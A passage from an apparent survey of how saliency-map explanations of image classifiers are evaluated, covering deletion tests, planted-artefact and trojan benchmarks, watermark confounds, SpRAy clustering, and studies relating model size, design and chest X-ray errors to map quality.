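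Shanklin and colleagues claim that the setting in which people use the explanation has to justify these choices. They test this on credit decisions. American lenders who refuse a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which compare the applicant with some approved profile. Since the notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the passing mark. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature.

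Other choices are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the applications. But correcting an error in the record of credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed reasons. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the Shapley ranking, since one purpose of the notice is to help people find errors. They don't think it settles the matter, because judging each factor by the effect of changing it alone also has faults.

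I think they are right that a measure needs a stated purpose. Someone looking for shortcuts would naturally compare the image with a photo of the same dog on grass, while a patient might want a different comparison. But even a well-chosen comparison can damage the image or leak the label, so a justified measure still needs to be tested.

### Seven saliency methods on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how such choices affect a current medical model. They used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116. The model was only moderately accurate (57%), though it was better at identifying malignant cases (an AUROC of 0.81).

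They ran deletion and insertion tests on seven saliency methods and varied how they removed a patch. They painted it black or white, using values far outside the range of the real scans, or filled it with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the scan unchanged but stops the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the deletion results for four of the methods and a random order, with lower scores being better.

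| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods looked about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looked slightly worse. The same HiResCAM maps were clearly better than random when attention masking was used instead. The black patches probably disrupted the model so badly that their position hardly mattered. A model that spread its probability evenly over three labels would give each about 0.33, and the random order already averaged 0.355, so a good map had little room to do better.

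Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the top-ranked method changed. Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, came first with black patches, and Grad-CAM came first with white ones. When they counted only the first 30% of patches removed under attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout led again, by 0.110 to 0.117. But the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap in all these comparisons, so the changes in ranking may be noise. The loss of nearly all contrast with random order under black patches is better supported.

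Some methods make a separate map for each label, while others make one map regardless of the label. To compare the two groups fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each label-specific method's maps over the three labels. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion result from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Grad-SAM, which had been well behind, now had the best result at 0.403. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had come from using a map specific to the label being explained.

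They recommend attention masking as the most principled way to remove a patch, and it did separate the methods best. That counts in its favour, but a test can separate methods widely and still rank them wrongly. Attention masking also works only for transformers.

### What these measures can still support

The tests are better at ruling methods out than at certifying them. A method that gives the same map for two models known to reason differently about a photo is not a reliable way to tell those models apart. If a method's maps do no better than random ones in a deletion test, the test gives no reason to trust them, although the breast MRI results show that the removal method may be the cause. The random maps should have patches of about the same size and shape as the real ones, since a random rectangle can easily beat scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry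 each map is alongside its score.

Comparisons between maps of the same model are more convincing when they hold under different protocols. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two label-specific methods under all four ways of removing a patch. This is decent evidence that their maps identified patches the model needed for its chosen label, but poor evidence about which of the two methods is better. Tomsett and colleagues also advise developers to use several measures and look for ways each can be tricked.

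A claim that a model relies on one feature is easier to support than a claim that a whole saliency map is accurate. For example, researchers swapped the laterality markers between chest X-rays. The altered images still looked much like ordinary X-rays, and swapping random patches as a control showed how much of the change in the model's output came from the editing itself. This settled whether the model used the markers, but not whether the rest of the map was right.

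## Tests in which the model's reasoning is known

Researchers can decide in advance what a model will rely on, which gives them a known answer to check its saliency maps against. In this set-up, called planted reasoning, they change a set of images so that only one feature predicts the label, train a network on those images, and see whether its saliency maps highlight that feature.

Before scoring maps, researchers have to confirm that the network uses the planted feature, because high accuracy doesn't prove that it does. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Their network could classify the images from the background alone, so they concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same images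 and found that it classified them well when shown only the background, only the animal, or both. A map that marked the animal may have been right, but the benchmark would have counted it as a mistake.

### Artefacts with shuffled labels

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by first limiting how well the original content of the photos can predict the labels. They keep each photo's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to the photos with one of the new labels. A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a model that clearly beats this cap must be using the artefact. With $r = 0.5$, the cap is 50%, and a model that ignored the artefact would have less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of scoring 95% or more on 200 test photos.

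They collected 1,200 photos of each of eight bird species and trained 100 networks, each on two species that are easy to confuse. The artefact was a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy, so nearly all of a saliency map's weight should have fallen where the artefact was. None of the five saliency methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its weight in a region that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a random map would place there.

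Only photos with one of the two labels had the watermark, so a network could also use its absence to choose the other label. The correct map for an unmarked photo then highlights the place where the watermark would have been. The saliency methods often found the watermark when it was present but missed that place when it was absent. Someone looking at those maps could easily misunderstand why the network had chosen the other label.

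The maps also responded poorly to changes in the networks. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have been relying more on the artefact, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear increase. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, which is a weakness because people can often spot a conspicuous watermark without a map.

With a larger $r$, the birds themselves become informative again, and a network may use both. The Shapley value gives a minimum for the artefact's share. Suppose a nearly perfect network has an accuracy of 0.5 with neither kind of feature, $a$ with only the bird, and 1 whenever it has the artefact. Averaging over the two orders in which one can reveal them gives

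$$v_{\text{artefact}} = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a)\big], \qquad v_{\text{bird}} = \tfrac12\big[(a - 0.5) + 0\big].$$

These add up to 0.5, so the artefact's share is $1.5 - a$. Since $a$ can't exceed $r$, the share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. For watermarks, the share SHAP assigned to the artefact fell as $r$ rose, as it should. The other artefacts showed no such trend. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, which divides up a model's output and not its accuracy, but it is hard to see why that would matter for a blur and not for a watermark.

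### From simple to complex reasoning

A planted watermark gives a network a simple rule to follow. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested whether maps can also show rules that combine several objects. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers label the 12 possible combinations according to a rule, train a network, and check that it is almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination. They then compare images that differ in a single object to confirm which objects the network uses.

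They trained networks to follow seven rules, two simple and five complex. The table shows four of the rules and, for each, what a correct map would mark in an image with the letter A and both boxes.

| Rule | Output | Correct map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for A, 1 for B | 0 | Letter |
| 1 if there is a large box | 1 | Large box |
| 1 if there are two boxes | 1 | Both boxes |
| With a small box, go by the letter; without one, go by the large box | 0 | Letter and small box |

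Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its weight fell on the right objects. On the simple rules, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image), guided backpropagation and the closely related deconvolution. Even for the methods that passed, adding an irrelevant object to the image shifted weight away from the relevant one, although the network's rule had not changed.

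On the complex rules, every method got worse. The best ones, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), only just reached the threshold on average. LRP starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. One variant of LRP succeeded on every combination of objects for the two-box rule, and no other method did so for any complex rule. The methods showed the same decline when tested on two larger networks.

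Part of this may be a limit of heatmaps in general. A map can give the small box a high value, but it can't show that the box is the network's cue to read the letter. Still, the test didn't require the map to express this rule, only to put most of its weight on the right objects.

Networks that reasoned differently also produced similar maps. Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object in the image, whichever rule the network followed. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for a network that read only the letter. If the task is to recognise letters, that network reasons soundly, unlike one that relies on the large box, but a viewer couldn't tell them apart from these maps.

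When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums, the worst scores fell further. On the combinations where it did worst, each method scored far below the threshold, even for simple rules. They therefore regard scores on the plain images as a rough upper limit on how well the methods can do on real photos.

### Trojans and backdoors

Security researchers also plant known reasoning in a network by deliberately training it to give a certain wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears. This flaw is called a trojan, or backdoor. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier for their 2023 paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley into a small share of the training photos and labelled those photos "bullfrog". When they then pasted the smiley into new photos, the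 network classified 95.8% of them as "bullfrog", which confirmed that adding the trigger causes the wrong output.

They then tested 16 saliency methods on two networks with trojans activated by pasted triggers. For 100 photos with a trigger, they measured how well each saliency map correlated with a mask of the trigger. Their baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score drops, consistently beat the baseline. Five other methods, including LIME and plain gradients, did slightly better than the baseline on average.

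The correlation is a strict measure, because a network may recognise a smiley patch by its eyes alone. But a method that can't beat an edge detector at finding the cause of a wrong answer would not help an engineer much. Casper and colleagues also point out that occlusion has known difficulties with very small or very large features and with sets of features, so its success here may not carry over to other flaws.

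Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduce the BackX benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. To score a map, BackX takes a photo with a trigger and replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest with the pixels at the same positions in the original, clean photo. If the map has found the trigger, the network should go back to the right label. The altered image is made only of pixels from two photos that the network can handle, so no grey holes disrupt the network. Unlike ROAR, BackX also keeps the network the same throughout.

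Let $x$ be the clean photo, $\tilde x$ the photo with the trigger, $\hat x$ the partly restored photo, and $f$ the network's score for the trigger's label. One of the measures is the fraction of the trigger's effect that remains:

$$\frac{f(\hat x) - f(x)}{f(\tilde x) - f(x)}.$$

In the husky example, the clean photo shows the husky on grass, and snow is the trigger. The shortcut model scores "husky" at 0.1 on grass and 1.0 on snow. Its true map ranks the snow first, and replacing the snow with grass lowers the score to 0.1, so the fraction is 0. The decoy map ranks the head first. Because the head is identical in both photos, replacing it leaves the score at 1.0, so the fraction is 1. Yang and colleagues also measure how far the score of the right label recovers, because a method might merely find pixels that disrupt the network.

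The comparison covered nine methods on three sets of images. Methods based on gradients or on integrating them generally beat Grad-CAM and a similar method, whose coarse maps are poorly suited to picking out individual pixels. Some choices that papers often leave unstated also affected the results. Ignoring the sign of the values consistently helped plain gradients, and Grad-CAM did better when applied to the network's final probabilities than to the raw scores behind them.

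Together, these benchmarks don't produce a reliable ranking of methods. Plain gradients were among the weakest methods in SMERF, but the gradient group did well in BackX. BackX left out occlusion, which ranked first among the 16 methods, because Yang and colleagues consider methods that alter the image unreliable and slow. The benchmarks more consistently show that most methods often miss a feature that the network certainly uses.

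### Highlighted watermarks

A method can also mark a feature that the network doesn't use. To detect this, a benchmark needs a second model whose inputs contain the same conspicuous feature but which has no reason to rely on it. SMERF has such models, but the benchmarks with watermarks and trojans mostly tested networks that did use the feature. A method that highlights every watermark would have done well on those benchmarks.

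In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the photo. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was no help in telling them apart. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random starts for each of five splits of the data, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUROC.

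| Training photos | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row confirms that the networks trained on confounded photos had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label. The networks trained on balanced photos did about equally well whether or not the watermark predicted the label.

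Clark and colleagues then made maps of the same test photos with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a variant of SHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. If the maps revealed the shortcut, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that had learned it. It was about 2 when the photo had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained on photos without watermarks.

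A second experiment used the brightness of the whole image. The researchers took 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this confounded version relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC dropped from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced photos. But for four of the five methods, the share of importance that went to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test photo was. The exception, deconvolution, gave more weight to brightness in darkened and lightened photos only when the network had learned the shortcut, as a good method should.

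They also reversed the number coding of the watermark photos, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and new networks learned them equally well. However, the SHAP variant and one variant of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. The formula for Integrated Gradients may explain this, because it weights each pixel by its distance from a reference image. If the reference is an image of zeros, reversing the coding changes it from black to white, so bright pixels that were far from the reference are now close to it.

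These results make a highlighted watermark poor evidence that a network has learned a shortcut, because saliency maps highlight the watermark almost as strongly when the network has not learned one. In the best-known example, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark did occur mostly with horses. The experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that the map might have looked similar if the network had ignored the watermark, though it does not show that the network did so.

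Their conclusion that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" is slightly too strong. A network can respond to a feature that doesn't predict the label. One trained on balanced photos may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, and one that has never seen a watermark may make more errors when one is present. The second network's AUROC did fall when watermarks appeared, so a faithful map could highlight them. The researchers also ignored the signs of the attribution values, so two pixels whose effects cancel out would both count as important. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these maps don't identify shortcuts than that they misrepresent the networks. It also covers only one type of network and doesn't include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion.

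BackX offers some contrary evidence on conspicuousness, since making a trigger more visible did not help the methods locate it. But that comparison included only networks that relied on the trigger, so it doesn't show how the maps would have looked for a network that did not rely on it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on it, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. Given the watermark experiment, the test should also include a second network that sees the feature just as often but can't use it to predict the label. The method fails if it highlights the feature equally for both networks. Engineers who suspect that a model uses a watermark in real photos can also add it to some photos and remove it from others, then see how the output changes. The chest X-ray study did a similar test by swapping laterality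 markers, which provided much better evidence than the saliency maps did.

### Why a clean map does not clear a model

A perfectly faithful map can also mislead people when it shows no shortcut. The earlier model, for example, answers "husky" if it finds either a dog's head or snow, so it will label an empty snowfield "husky". But if the photo shows a husky on grass, there is no snow to mark, so the faithful map marks only the head and looks exactly like the map of a sound model.

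Looking at more photos helps, but slowly. If a shortcut appears in a share $q$ of the photos, the chance that $n$ random photos all lack it is $(1-q)^n$. For a shortcut in 2% of photos, a viewer who checks the maps for 50 photos will see no sign of it 36% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 149 photos, even if every map is accurate and the viewer recognises the shortcut at once.

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes it practical to examine a large number of maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

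1. Make a map for every image, usually with LRP. The maps can also come from a deeper layer of the network.
2. Measure how similar the maps are. For two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, a common choice is $s_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. Keep these values only for each map's nearest neighbours.
3. Treat the maps as points in a network of links weighted by similarity, and use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to describe each map with a few numbers.
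4. Group the maps by these numbers, and look at examples from each group to work out what the model was doing.

In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red, while the remaining zeros and all other digits were white. SpRAy sorted the maps of the zeros into two clear groups, depending on whether the network relied on colour or shape. Someone who looked at the maps of only a few white zeros would have seen only the reliance on shape.

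Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on harder cases. They used five image tasks, four of them in two versions. Each version usually had 1,000 images and a shortcut that matched the label in nearly every image of at least one class. Ordinary validation did not reveal the shortcuts. In one version, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background predicted the answer 98% of the time. The network scored 97.5% on validation images, which had the same shortcut, but only 1.8% on the worst group of a balanced test.

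SpRAy worked very well on that task, assigning the wrong background to only 3 of the 1,000 images. It did much worse on photos of faces where the boldness of a watermark predicted whether the person was smiling. Of the 30 photos it picked out as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, only 6 were correct. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups. Overall, the researchers got labels good enough for further experiments in five of the nine versions.

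Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic grouping almost never succeeded, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups themselves. They tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they acknowledge that someone without that knowledge might not have found the same groups. They also noticed that maps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily produce good groups, while some ugly ones did. Good groups seemed to depend on whether the maps were consistent within a group and different between groups.

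Some of the groups reflected features that nobody had planted. In microscope images of tissue, SpRAy grouped together the images in which a black bar covered part of the picture. The bar occurred only in images of healthy tissue, so the network could have used it. But Clark and colleagues found that conspicuous features can dominate maps even when they don't predict the label, so similar maps may only reflect similar-looking images. An engineer can test whether the network relies on such a feature, for example by adding the bar to images of cancerous tissue.

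SpRAy also can't find a shortcut that appears in none of the images. For such cases, Casper and colleagues tested methods that generate images from scratch to provoke a given output. They found these more practical for debugging than saliency methods, though far from reliable. These methods don't need an existing image that contains the trigger, but a person still has to recognise it in a generated image, which often looks strange.

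### Are planted features a fair test?

One objection to all these benchmarks is that their planted features, such as a smiley that makes the model classify any image as a bullfrog, are not much like the shortcuts networks learn by themselves. Planted features could be easier to find, because they are conspicuous and a single one decides the output. If so, the methods are even weaker than their poor results suggest, since a method that misses an easy feature is unlikely to find a subtle one. The lower scores on stadium backgrounds support this interpretation.

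The worry that planted features are strange is harder to answer. A network may process a trojan differently from the features it learned from ordinary photos, so a method could fail on trojans and still work well on ordinary features. Casper and colleagues made four of their trojans more natural by relabelling photos that already contained an object, so that a photo with a fork in it became a "cicada", but they tested the saliency methods only on the pasted patches. They describe the benchmark as one source of evidence, not a sufficient measure. Zhou and colleagues came closer to natural training by letting the birds predict the label again, and most methods still failed to follow the change.

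FunnyBirds, a benchmark that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, consists of computer-generated birds whose species depends on their combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The network can rely on any of these parts, which are legitimate evidence rather than planted artefacts. To find out which ones it uses, the researchers remove a part, render the bird again and record how the output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. The researchers can then compare each part's measured effect with the importance that an explanation gives it.

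This answers much of the objection about strangeness, because the features define the species and several matter at once. But redundant parts can still look unimportant when the researchers remove them one at a time, and the birds are still cartoons on artificial backgrounds. A method that does well on them has passed a fairer test than the smiley, but nobody can check in the same way whether it would do as well on a chest X-ray.

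## Whether sounder models get better maps

If a good map requires a model that reasons soundly, maps should improve as models do. Researchers have looked for this in larger networks, in newer designs, and in correct individual decisions compared with incorrect ones.

Their results are easy to misread because "better maps" can mean more plausible maps or more faithful ones, and because nearly all of these studies record whether the model's output was correct, not whether its reasoning was sound. When the maps are true, plausibility should rise with soundness, while faithfulness should stay the same. Of the two husky models, for example, only the sound one has a map that falls mainly on the animal, but both maps should be equally faithful. Accuracy can't be used to measure soundness, since both models label the husky on snow correctly.

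### Larger models

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters. The images were chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, photos of pets, and chest X-rays with pneumothorax (air around the lung). Cedro and Chlebus made maps with five saliency methods and compared them with annotations using Relevance Rank Accuracy and a new measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive values inside the annotated region and the share of negative values outside it. Both scores measure plausibility. The study measured how accurate the networks were, but not whether they reasoned soundly.

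Network size made little difference to the score. In 90 comparisons between networks of the same family, the largest network scored significantly better in only 11. Smaller networks matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Pretraining on other images raised the score in 15 of 60 comparisons, while networks trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15.

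However, the larger networks were hardly more accurate. On the COVID-19 X-rays and the pet photos, all but one of the results had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The study is therefore good evidence that size alone does not make maps more plausible, but weak evidence about what happens when a model improves. On the pet photos, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was almost perfectly accurate and had the best map score in seven of ten comparisons, which hints that better models may get better maps. But two pretrained transformers were just as accurate, and their maps were no more plausible than those of networks trained from scratch.

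The Relevance Rank Accuracy scores for pneumothorax are all below 0.04, although most of the networks reached an AUROC of about 0.86. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the annotated regions. But the scores are less alarming than they look, because a random map's expected score on this measure is the annotated region's share of the image, which is tiny here.

| Images | Random map | Lowest and highest average scores |
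|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

The best pneumothorax score is more than twice the chance level, while the best pet score is about 1.5 times chance. The near-zero numbers mostly reflect the size of the target, which Cedro and Chlebus also mention as a possible cause. For Grad-CAM, the target is smaller than the map can resolve. The last layer of a ResNet divides a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels, while the average annotated pneumothorax covers 709. Many of the scores are still close to chance, so they aren't evidence that the maps found the pneumothorax, but they don't show that the networks ignored it either.

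Grad-CAM's Dual-Polarity Precision should also be compared with chance. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its score is half the share of the map inside the region, and a random map of this kind would average about 0.15 on the pet photos. Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline as 0, which makes Grad-CAM's scores of 0.155 to 0.225 look better than they are.

### More accurate models and less faithful maps

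Comparing faithfulness between models requires a score that doesn't depend on how each model spreads its reliance. The deletion test fails here, because it gives better scores to models that rely on few regions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, proposed a score that avoids this problem:

1. Fine-tune the network on photos, half of which have one random patch blanked, so that a blank patch is no longer an out-of-distribution input.
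2. Divide each test photo into 16 patches, blank one at a time, and record how far the score for the correct label drops.
3. Add up the map's values within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, and average it over all the photos.

If $d_m$ is the drop from blanking patch $m$ and $a_m$ is the sum of the map's values there, the score for one photo is

$$\rho\big((a_1,\dots,a_{16}),\,(d_1,\dots,d_{16})\big),$$

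where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The patches in training are random, so their positions can't reveal the label, and one fine-tuned network serves for every saliency method.

With three regions instead of 16 patches, the true maps of both husky models score 1. The decoy also scores 1 on the sound model, because it puts the regions in the right order, but it scores −0.5 on the shortcut model. A model's reliance on snow therefore doesn't by itself lower a map's score.

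On real networks, Hesse and colleagues found that saliency maps became less faithful as accuracy rose. From an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one, ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.8%, while faithfulness scores fell. Most saliency methods also scored lower on a wider version of ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, where the best method that works on any network reached only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network that judges small patches separately and combines the results, reached 0.80, but its accuracy was only 68.4%.

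The study measured accuracy, not soundness, so these results don't show that accurate networks reason badly. More likely, accurate networks are harder to summarise with one number per patch. BagNet-33, like the husky models, just adds up the evidence from each region. If a network can recognise a dog from either the head or the body, its output barely changes when one is missing, so blanking single patches reveals less about it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches. In SMERF, where Kim and colleagues knew what the networks relied on, the maps also got worse when the rules involved several objects.

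A map's score can change even when the model and its reasoning stay the same. When Hesse and colleagues computed maps from the network's final probabilities instead of the raw outputs behind them, nearly every method scored worse.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also come apart when researchers train networks to withstand noise. Such networks tend to produce more plausible maps, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, asked whether the maps are more faithful too. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which replaces fixed weights with probability distributions. Their test repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map $a$ to the image,

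$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a,$$

and records how quickly accuracy falls compared with adding random noise. A faithful map should change the important pixels most and so do more damage.

No type of network consistently had more faithful maps across the six saliency methods and four image collections. The Bayesian network did better when Nielsen and colleagues used plain gradients, one of the two best methods in the test. But the test favours gradients almost by design, because a gradient shows the direction in which a small change has the greatest effect. So the fact that the noise-resistant networks have more plausible maps doesn't prove that those maps are more accurate.

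### Newer network designs

A saliency method may suit one network design better than another, which complicates any comparison between models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including several types of transformer, with the same 1,000 photos. They ranked the methods on each network by their pointing game scores and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking on every network. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

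The pointing game was a poor guide to plausibility in this test because the boxes around the objects covered 59% of the average photo. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the map inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on those networks, compared with 0.18 for a random map. The table gives this share for four of the networks.

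| Network | Grad-CAM | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Someone using Grad-CAM would conclude that EfficientViT-B2 relies mostly on areas outside the object, while someone using VarGrad would conclude that it relies on the object about as much as ResNet-50 does. At least one of these conclusions must be wrong. Nishankar and colleagues suspect Grad-CAM, which assumes that each cell of the last layer describes the matching part of the photo. In EfficientViT, attention mixes information from the whole photo into every cell, so a bright cell may not mean that the evidence is at that place.

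These scores measure plausibility, and the study didn't examine whether the models reason soundly. It also included two measures of faithfulness, but their results were mostly inconclusive. One correlates a map's values with the change in the model's output after random sets of pixels are altered. Its averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual photos typically varied by more than 0.2, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. The other gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on another transformer, MaxViT-S. Nishankar and colleagues tested only the standard settings of the correlation measure, with fewer repetitions than usual, so better settings might show differences between the methods. They also discarded the signs of all the maps' values, which hurt the better methods in experiments by Hesse and colleagues.

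The networks differed in size as well as design, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so Nishankar and colleagues don't claim to have separated the effects of size and design. But the disagreement in the table occurs within a single network, so differences in size can't explain it.

### Right and wrong decisions on chest X-rays

Averages over a whole model may hide a relation that appears in single decisions. If a model errs when it relies on the wrong part of an image, an odd map could warn a doctor about a particular mistake. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on an unusually large scale. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on X-rays of other NIH patients and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital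 and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray.

An ordinary localisation score wouldn't work for this purpose, because a false alarm has no lesion to compare the map with. Chapagai and colleagues therefore checked whether the map fell inside the chest. They outlined the lungs and heart on each X-ray, enlarged the outline slightly, and computed a score they call anatomical enrichment:

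$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map, enrichment is 1.6. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. Enrichment is only a rough measure of plausibility. The study compares it with whether the decision was correct, not with whether the network reasoned soundly.

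Chapagai and colleagues focused on flags, decisions in which a network reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital. They measured how well different scores separated right flags from wrong ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. They mainly compared enrichment with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting the finding. They also built a detector that combined this confidence with how well the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed, and checked whether adding enrichment improved it. The table shows the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM maps.

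| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was close to chance at the two American hospitals and worse than confidence at every site. For the transformer, it scored between 0.522 and 0.536. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the detector, for either network at any site. Wrong flags usually looked as plausible as correct ones, with the convolutional network's median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both.

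In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing flags by enrichment gave a slightly higher share of errors than keeping them all.

### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

In Hanoi, correct flags tended to have higher enrichment, but adding enrichment made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the detector on NIH X-rays, as a hospital would have to do before using the network somewhere new. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with higher enrichment were slightly more often wrong. The detector therefore counted high enrichment as weak evidence of an error, the opposite of the pattern in Hanoi.

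Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8, and flags for fluid around the lungs always have 1.4. High enrichment then goes with errors at a hospital where heart flags are wrong more often, and with correct decisions at one where fluid flags are wrong more often. But enrichment doesn't help anyone tell a right heart flag from a wrong one at either hospital.

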